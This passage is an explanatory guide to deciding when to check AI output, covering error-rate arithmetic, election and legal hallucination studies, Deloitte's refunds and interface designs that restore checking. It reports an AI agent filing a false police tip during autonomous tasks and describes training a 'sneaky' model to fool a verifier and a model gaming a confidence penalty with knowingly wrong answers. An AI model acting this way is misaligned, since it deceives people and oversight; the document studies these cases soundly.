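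Checking has to fall a long way to cancel the improvement, though. The 5 percent model lets fewer errors through than the old one whenever *cd* is above 12 percent, which staff could achieve by checking a quarter of the summaries and catching half of the errors in them. A model with an error rate below 4.4 percent lets fewer through even if nobody checks anything. When checking collapses, staff also do 600 fewer checks a year, which saves 50 hours at five minutes each. A manager might happily accept one more escaped error in exchange for that time, but she would be wrong to think that fewer errors were getting through.

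Gans, who helped design an AI teaching assistant for university courses, accepts that people pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. Some professors have told him they want the assistant to be imperfect so that students stay alert. He argues that the same reasoning would lead them to choose a textbook with known errors.

The formula's accuracy depends on the value used for *c*, which should be the share of wrong outputs that people check. This can be very different from the share of all outputs that they check. When the analyst checked only the summaries of her short audits, she checked three-quarters of all her summaries but only about 13 percent of the wrong ones. With well-placed hedges, the share checked was higher among wrong outputs than among all outputs.

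She also has to decide what counts as one output. If a page contains 20 claims and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the page has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error.

### How to measure the quantities

To estimate *p*, the department can draw summaries at random and have someone compare each with its audit, without a time limit. It can estimate *c* from logs or direct observation, and *d* by planting errors.

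Two reviewers can also estimate *d* without planting errors. Suppose they read the same batch separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 6 of the 10 errors her colleague found, so her catch rate is about 60 percent. If her 12 errors are 60 percent of the total, the batch contains about 20. Together they found 16, so both missed about 4. The estimate of missed errors is usually too low, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

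Checking a random sample of briefings that people have already used is simpler than using the formula, because any error in them has got through. But the sample needs to be fairly large. Even if 100 briefings contain no errors, 3 percent of all used briefings could still contain one, since at that rate a sample of 100 would be clean about one time in twenty.

### Error rates in 2026

A user with no sample of her own can start from published error rates for a similar task. In October 2026 the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chat and search products on questions voters were typing into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9 percent, the mistake could have misled a voter,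 for example into missing a deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

The 13.9 percent average is a poor guide to any one product. On the voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to NPR's story on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version.

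Other tests from 2026 produced very different numbers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that when researchers at Forum AI scored chatbots' accuracy on news, the scores ranged from 91.1 percent for ChatGPT to 57.1 percent for Grok. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots, in which some got basic information wrong as much as 48 percent of the time.

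| Task | What the testers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics | A stated fact was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% | Gardner |
| Voting logistics | The answer could mislead a voter | 5.9% | Gardner |
| All election questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% | Gardner |
| Voter guides | Basic information was wrong | Up to 48% | Wilkins |
| Foreign propaganda | The chatbot did not correctly debunk a false narrative | About 25% | NPR |
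| News | Shortfall from a perfect accuracy score | 9% to 43%, by chatbot | Statement |

Most of this spread probably comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as errors. The 5.9 percent figure is more useful than the 13.9 percent figure for deciding whether to check, because an outdated detail that misleads nobody does no harm. Knowing how people would do without the chatbot also helps. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

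A low error rate can also hide refusals. In the voting test, 32 percent of the Spanish answers were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

None of these rates applies to the analyst's work. She gives the chatbot the document it needs, while voters asked about deadlines that change. Her own sample of 50 summaries would be better evidence.

### When a check pays

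A check pays for itself on average when

$$p \times d \times \text{loss} > \text{cost of the check}$$

Here the loss from an error is the amount the user saves by catching it now instead of letting it through. Suppose 2 percent of outputs are wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and each check costs $5 of someone's time. Checking then catches an average of one error per 100 outputs, at a cost of $500, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from an error is more than $500.

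A cheap check can be a poor choice if it rarely catches errors. Suppose the analyst asks the chatbot whether its summary is right, and this exposes 1 percent of the errors. If asking also costs her $5, the loss from an error would have to exceed $25,000 to justify it. Opening the audit might take longer but catch 95 percent of the errors.

The same arithmetic helps her choose between checks. Suppose her time is worth $1 a minute and she makes these guesses about one summary:

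| What she could check | Chance of an error | Catch rate | Loss if it escapes | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figure behind a proposed budget cut | 3% | 95% | $20,000 | $570 | $2 |
| Whether the summary omits a major finding | 10% | 80% | $5,000 | $400 | $60 |
| Page references | 10% | 95% | $20 | $1.90 | $10 |
| A background paragraph | 5% | 60% | $10 | $0.30 | $15 |

She should check the budget figure first, although it is the item least likely to be wrong, and then look for omissions. The losses are guesses, but she would make the same choices if every loss were five times as large or a fifth as large.

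If checking takes most of the time the model saved, the analyst should ask whether to use the model at all. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that this can happen, and that overworked people then cut corners. In the puzzle experiment, the break-even accuracy was 37.5 percent, but participants had no way to check and lost nothing by being wrong. An analyst whose mistakes have serious consequences needs a much more accurate model for using it to be better than reading the audit herself.

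The rule also treats a hundred losses of $500 as being as bad as one loss of $50,000. A company may be able to accept that, but someone who would lose her job or licence over a single error should check more than the rule recommends.

### Errors that cluster

Suppose a law firm files 100 briefs with ten citations each, and 20 of the 1,000 citations are invented. The average error rate is 2 percent however the invented citations are distributed. If 20 briefs contain one each, a lawyer who checks one citation in every brief will find about two of the invented citations. If two briefs contain all 20, she will find one in each and can find the other 18 by checking the rest of those briefs.

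Spot checks work well on clustered errors only if the checker responds to the first error by checking everything near it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

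Errors can also cluster in outputs that nobody checks, as they did in the analyst's long audits. In the voting test, Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors, so a newspaper that sampled only ChatGPT's answers would have greatly underestimated the risk to voters.

### Errors that many users share

When a thousand people each look up a registration deadline, a few will misread it, in different ways. If they all ask the same chatbot instead, it may give most of them the same wrong date, and comparing dates with a neighbour is then unlikely to reveal the error.

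This makes a check by the developer much more valuable than a check by any one user. If 2 percent of answers are wrong and a check catches half of the errors, a $5 check is worth it for one user only when a wrong answer would cost them more than $500. If the developer makes the same check on an answer that 1,000 people will use, it is worth it when a wrong answer would cost each of them more than 50 cents.

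Errors also spread after publication. Courts quote invented citations when discussing them, and those decisions go into the databases that lawyers search. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis is adding a notice to such decisions that they contain "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". A lawyer who copies a citation from a search result without reading the notice could spread the error further.

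### Second reviewers

If two people review the same work independently and each catches 70 percent of the errors, 9 errors in 100 get past both of them. But each may check less carefully because the other is also looking. If that halves both catch rates to 35 percent, 42 errors in 100 get through, more than the 30 that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

Several people read every court filing, including the lawyer, the opposing side and the judge. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals panel threw out an order from a judge who had sided with a party that apparently relied on invented cases. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, calls it the first known ruling of its kind. The judge may have assumed that a lawyer wouldn't cite a case without reading it, which used to be a fairly safe assumption.

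A manager can find out whether a second reviewer adds anything by planting errors in work that the first reviewer has already approved. She shouldn't add up catch rates measured separately for each reviewer, since those rates don't show how people behave when they share the job.

### Invented citations in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, is the best-known record of AI errors that got through. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI invented, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases as of late November. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 with more than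 five weeks left.

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which would mean a lower *p*, but lawyers may also be checking more. The count would also fall if opponents and judges were missing more errors, because a case enters the database only if an error gets past the lawyer and somebody else notices it.

Errors in AI-assisted legal documents may be getting harder to spot. *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, in Advocate Magazine, explains that a database search will expose an invented case but not a real one cited for a point it doesn't support. A federal appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). Training can also shift a model's errors from obvious to subtle.

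Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, counted one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. Lawyers wrote many of the filings in those cases without AI, and Clio acknowledges that it counted only the errors somebody caught, so the figure isn't an error rate for AI-assisted filings.

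The lawyers in these cases did not search for the cited cases by name, which takes about a minute per citation, or $5 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, which is as long as 180 searches would take. Avoiding the $1,000 fine is enough to justify the search when more than one citation in 200 is invented, assuming that a search exposes every invented case and that the court notices every one that gets through.

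Some penalties are heavier. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. But many lawyers probably lose less than the harm they cause. Charlotin told AFP that some still win because they were right on the merits, and a New York judge complained that invented citations waste the other party's time and money as well as the court's. A lawyer who counts only her own likely losses will check less than she should. Catching a real case that doesn't support the point also costs more than catching an invented one, because someone has to read the passage. Ten minutes of reading costs $50, so it makes sense to start with the citations the argument depends on.

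### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 the Australian government commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report came out on 4 July 2025 (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*). According to Paoli (2025), the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

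A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist. Officials at the government department, DEWR, learned of the complaint through a media enquiry, which is included in the department's emails. Deloitte's reviewers and the department's own readers both had a chance to find the errors first. The department may reasonably have thought it was paying Deloitte to check.

Someone at Deloitte needed to look up each reference and find the quotation in the judgment. Even if the report had 200 references and each took five minutes, this would have taken about 17 hours. At A$300 an hour, that is roughly A$5,000. The refund was about 20 times as much, not counting any damage to the firm's reputation.

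The refund doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, November 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that allegedly attached real researchers' names to studies that don't exist. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Western Australia's attempt to get its money back for a universities report that contained fake references and wrong sums. Three reports are too few to estimate an error rate for a firm that writes thousands, but they suggest that a client should look up a handful of references before accepting a report. This takes half an hour, and a handful may be enough because references invented by one model are likely to come in clusters.

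### Clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes to draft their notes on appointments. Axios describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year medical students used AI drafts to revise their own notes. The quality of their notes generally didn't decline, but the AI drafts often left out important details, such as how long the patient had had symptoms.

The students had already written their own version, so they could compare the draft with it. A doctor who signs the draft without making a similar comparison skips the check that worked for them. If comparing each draft with what she remembers takes two minutes, she would spend 40 minutes a day on 20 patients, which could be a large part of the time the scribe saves her.

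Her catch rate also depends on when she checks. Just after the appointment, she may notice that the draft doesn't mention the patient's three weeks of headaches. A month later she probably won't remember them, and a colleague who reads the note can't tell that they are missing. If she can't check every draft in full, she could use the time before the patient leaves the room to check the few details that would change the treatment.

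### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. No user had asked about a murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026).

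Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

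Adding a line to the instructions would have been easy, though a model doesn't always follow instructions. Blocking the software from sending forms to real websites would have been more reliable, but some example tasks would have been lost. Anthropic could also have searched its logs each day for submitted forms. That wouldn't have stopped the tip, but it could have cut the delay in finding it from months to a day, which matters a lot when an automated system might repeat the same mistake.

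The tip is marked as spam in the police website's records, and no detective received it. Officials haven't explained why it went to spam, so Anthropic can't count on that happening again. This error did little harm, but the loss in the rule for checking is the average harm across all the outcomes that could have followed, including a detective spending days on a witness who didn't exist.

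## How to restore checking and keep people able to do it

People can know which checks are worth making and still not make them. An organisation can try to change its staff's habits, the interface they use, the model, or who does the checking. Each remedy takes time, costs money or reduces accuracy. Some also make people reject right answers along with wrong ones.

### Habits and practice errors

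For a September 2026 report, Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had signed up for its courses on using AI. About half described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or a colleague. The interviews included 18 accounts of an error that someone had missed, and half of the people who gave them said the experience had changed how they work. Some now have Claude quote the source text before it analyses anything, and others approve each step of a long task instead of reviewing only at the end. These were keen users describing their own behaviour, so the interviews are more useful as a list of habits to try than as evidence that the habits work.

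An organisation can plant errors in the work that staff review and tell them afterwards which ones they missed, much as airports add images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff see. Suppose a reviewer reads 50 summaries a month and one contains an error. If she misses it, she will probably never know. If the organisation plants three more, she has four errors to find and gets some idea of how many she is missing. Jones and colleagues found that people grew warier of a bad assistant only when they got this kind of feedback.

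Little direct evidence shows that practice with planted errors helps chatbot users, and the older research gives some reason for doubt. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Someone also has to write convincing errors and remove every one before the work goes out, because a planted error that reaches the analyst's manager is as harmful as a real one.

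### Answering before the AI does

People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's will at least notice when the two differ. Asking for their answer first is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs before chatbots were common. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Most had help from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

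| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (implied by the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With the forcing functions, people followed 48 percent of the wrong suggestions, down from 64 percent. They still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and the forcing functions seem to have slightly reduced how much people gained from it when it was right, so their overall score hardly changed.

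The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Participants found the forcing functions more complex than the plain version. The benefit was somewhat larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may be least helpful to the people least inclined to check.

A later test with a language model was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed a model's plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

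People who did the assumptions exercise overrelied less than those who did the what-if exercise, but not significantly less than the control group, which did no exercise, although the abstract says the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the control group. These exercises didn't clearly help people find the errors, but plans may still be a good place to check, since users of coding agents reject them far more often than single actions.

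A designer can also have the model withhold its answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested this in one version of its law school test questions, where the model argued for an answer without stating it and people had to work out which one it meant. Among people whose own answer differed from the model's, the share who kept theirs when the model was wrong rose from 44 to 63 percent. The share who switched when it was right fell from 66 to 58 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

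If both changes are real, withholding the answer helps only when the model is wrong in a large enough share *w* of these disagreements:

$$19w > 8(1-w), \qquad w > \frac{8}{27} \approx 0.30$$

The true threshold is higher, because keeping their own answer helps people only if it is right, and participants answered just 36 percent of the questions correctly by themselves. If a model is usually right, withholding its answer would probably do more harm than good.

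All this friction takes effort, which isn't always useful. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own response before it replied, and another made them hold down four keys to read its answer. All six increased workload and time compared with an ordinary chatbot, though people also felt that the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero didn't test whether anyone caught more errors. Holding down four keys seems unlikely to help, since it makes the answer harder to read.

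### Warnings on doubtful passages

A warning on a specific figure shows people where to look, which a standing disclaimer can't do. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used a search tool built on GPT-3, an early language model, to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. On the last of three questions, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, 26 percent of people without warnings chose the right car. The share was 53 percent when the tool marked in red the figures that the model had given a probability of 50 percent or less, and 58 percent when it also marked the other figures in green.

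The colour warnings made people check more, mostly where it was needed. Among people with warnings who put the whole comparison into their first query, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up on the second question, where the answers were reliable, and 15 of 31 did so on the third. Without warnings, 2 of 19 did so on each question. But checking was unusually rewarding in this study, because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third question, so a second query usually gave the right figure.

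In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on documents more like the analyst's. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company files, using a model's answers that sometimes contained planted errors. They could open the files to check. They got 78 percent right without highlighting and 84 percent when the screen highlighted suspect sentences. When it used one colour for contradictions of the source and another for unsupported claims, they got 88 percent, though the extra four points could be due to chance.

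Those warnings were unusually accurate. In a separate test, Kamei and colleagues switched the labels on half of the answers. People got 79 percent of the questions right with the false labels and 90 percent with the true ones. The two sets of questions were different, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

A designer therefore has to choose carefully what triggers a warning. Another version of the law school questions highlighted words the model had given a low probability. More people kept their own answer when the model was wrong (62 percent, up from 44), but fewer switched to the model's answer when it was right (52 percent, down from 66). At these rates, the highlighting would help only if the model was wrong in at least 44 percent of the disagreements.

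Low probability may be a poor guide to which words need checking, partly because a word can be improbable just because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study of 30 programmers, compared highlighting improbable code with highlighting code that a second model expected a programmer to change. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the likely changes were highlighted.

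### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations often fail to reduce overreliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this happens when checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it.

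In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who got an explanation followed wrong answers about as often as people who didn't. In hard mazes, where reading the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people who got one followed wrong answers less often. People also followed wrong answers less often when explanations were easier to read and when rewards for accuracy were larger.

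Layout alone can make checking easier. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people look for errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. They found 73.5 percent of the errors when the solutions were ordinary text and 85.6 percent when an interactive diagram showed the same steps. They also took less time per problem with the diagram, 58 seconds rather than 65. Nine in ten solutions in the collection contained an error, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often people would reject a correct solution.

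Making a model's answers easier to read can also make people more likely to accept them. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts that a model's reasoning drew on made people about 15 seconds faster at judging its answers, but also more likely to accept them. Kamei and colleagues found a possible example of the same problem. When they added written reasons to their two-colour warnings, quiz scores didn't improve, and people opened the files about 9 times per 20 answers, compared with 12 without the reasons. The drop could be due to chance, but some participants said the reasons let them answer at once. They also ranked this version as the most useful.

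An explanation probably helps the analyst most when it points her to the evidence. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to quote the exact passage behind each claim, give the page number, and label any claim that has no source. She can then check a figure in seconds, but she has to open the page, because a model can also invent a quotation.

### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can train a model to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a small model as the checker, or verifier, and trained it to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. They repeated this cycle so that the verifier kept learning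 from new sneaky solutions.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky model's. The improvement is encouraging because nobody had trained the helpful model on human ratings. But the procedure also produces a model that misleads people well, which the developer has to keep out of the product.

Training for checkability can also make a model less accurate, a loss that researchers call the *legibility tax*. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether anyone checks. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and reviewers catch 40 percent of its errors, while a more checkable one is right 88 percent of the time and reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors. If people review everything, they miss 6 errors per 100 outputs from the first model and 3.6 from the second. If nobody reviews anything,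 10 errors per 100 outputs go uncaught from the first and 12 from the second.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the legibility tax, the loss of accuracy that can come from training a model to write solutions that are easy to check. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. In the experiments, this made solutions more legible without reducing accuracy. The paper leaves tests with human readers to future work, so it isn't yet clear how much the rewriting helps people check solutions.

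Developers can also train a model to state how sure it is. Suppose its answer has a probability *p* of being right and it states a confidence of *q*. The developer subtracts (1 − *q*)² from its reward if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. The average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the stated confidence, and that term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average if it states 30 percent and 0.57 if it states 90 percent.

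If a developer uses this penalty alone, a model can avoid it entirely by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating a confidence of zero. If the developer also gives one point for each right answer, a model that states its true probability of being right, *p*, earns *p*² on average, so it also gains by being right more often. So in principle, training a model to state its confidence honestly doesn't have to make it less accurate. The commercial cost may be harder to avoid, since hedges put people off the AI search engine in the medical experiment.

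### Tests and second models

An automated test takes almost no effort to repeat, so it can cover every output when a person could check only a few. The analyst's department could have a program confirm that each quotation in a summary appears on the page cited, but the program couldn't confirm that the summary interprets the quotation correctly.

A second model can check for misinterpretation if it has both the audit and the summary. Suppose it reviews 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, and flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 4 percent of the right ones. It would flag 16 wrong claims and about 39 right ones, so a person would have about 55 claims to check instead of 1,000. Four errors would remain among the roughly 945 claims the person doesn't check.

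GPT-5, which chose the warnings for Kamei and colleagues, did better than this. It flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors and 19 of the 501 sound ones. But GPT-5 had also written the answers, and planted errors may be easier to spot than mistakes a model makes on its own.

Anthropic recommends having a fresh copy of the model review the work. This seems sensible because the copy hasn't already argued for the answer, but it may still miss the same errors as the original. The models that Park and colleagues tested failed to notice many omitted steps, as people did. An organisation that has a model check for wrong figures should therefore have a person look for what is missing.

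### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a machine can check a proof so thoroughly that its author's reliability no longer matters. The author writes a theorem and its proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. Several of the AI-generated mathematical results of 2026 came with Lean proofs, so mathematicians could accept them without trusting the model or the company behind it. They still rely on the checking program, but people can examine that program far more closely than every proof.

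Lean can't check whether a formal theorem matches what people meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A model might write a formal version that defines a prime as any number above 1 that isn't divisible by a *larger* number. No positive number is divisible by a larger one, so every number above 1 would count as prime. The proof would then be trivial, because every even number is the sum of its two halves, as 12 is 6 plus 6, and Lean would accept it.

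A person who reads the definition will see the mistake. A proof may run to thousands of lines while the theorem and its definitions fit on a page or two, so a human has much less to read, but she still has to read it. Likewise, when a machine proves that software meets its specification, somebody still has to decide whether the specification describes what the user wanted. Most office work can't be checked this way, because nobody can write a formal statement of "this summary contains everything my manager needs".

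### Whether people stay able to check

All of these remedies need somebody who can recognise an error. Anthropic's interviewees cited lack of expertise more often than any other reason, including lack of time, for finding Claude's work hard to judge. If using AI weakens people's skills, it could also make them worse at checking AI's output.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. One group solved fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give the answer on request, while a control group worked without AI. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

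| | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying. The repeat screened people with a test they took without AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping could be due to chance in the repeat, but not in the other two trials.

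How people used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. In the repeat experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, and the control group solved 77 percent. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

In Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, Liu says the concern is losing "the productive struggle that builds skill over time". The trials can't show that loss, because the researchers tested people immediately and only once. The control group had practised on the earlier questions without help, so part of the gap may be practice the AI group missed. Pay didn't depend on right answers, and some people may simply have been annoyed to lose the tool. Nobody in the trials had to check an AI's work, although someone who gives up sooner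 on a fraction problem may well give up sooner on a tedious check too.

Liu and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to professional work. In one, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 percent. This is worrying because it concerns an established skill and real patients. But the researchers didn't assign AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

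In Anthropic's small randomised study of coding skills (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had learned with the assistant scored 50 percent and the others scored 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. This shows that the AI group learned less about the new library, not that they lost a skill they already had.

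These studies make a long-term loss plausible but don't establish it. To do that, researchers would need to assign some people to use AI for months and others to work without it, then test how well everyone works alone and how many planted errors they catch. Meanwhile, the analyst could summarise one audit in ten herself before opening the chatbot's version. This would keep her in practice and show her what the chatbot tends to leave out.

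### A checking plan for one summary

Suppose the analyst has a new sixty-page audit, and her manager will use her briefing to decide on a budget cut. She asks the chatbot for a one-page summary that gives a quotation and page number for each claim or labels the claim as unsourced. The summary contains 20 claims. She decides which to check by comparing the harm each check is likely to prevent with the effort it would take.

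| Part of the summary | How much to check | What she does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major findings | All | Reads the audit's findings before opening the summary, lists those her manager needs, then compares | 60 |
| The figure behind the budget cut | All | Opens the page and redoes the sum | 2 |
| Two claims labelled as having no source | All | Finds a source or deletes the claim | 5 |
| Twelve other factual claims | A sample | Compares four, chosen at random, with the audit | 8 |
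| Five background claims, and the page references | None | Leaves them as they are | 0 |

Reading the findings takes most of the time, but it is the only step that can reveal an omission. Reading them first also gives her a list of her own before she sees the chatbot's. If she has only ten minutes, she can check the budget figure and skim the findings.

Checking four of the twelve claims at random can show her that the summary is bad, but not that every claim is right. If three claims are wrong, she will find at least one about 75 percent of the time. If only one is wrong, she will miss it two times out of three. When she finds an error, she should check the other eight claims as well.

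She could also have a second model compare all twelve claims with the audit, then check any it flags. She should still check her own four, chosen at random, because they may reveal errors the second model misses. Afterwards she writes down how many claims she checked, how many were wrong and which model wrote the summary. If the audit were routine and no decision depended on it, she could check only the main figure.
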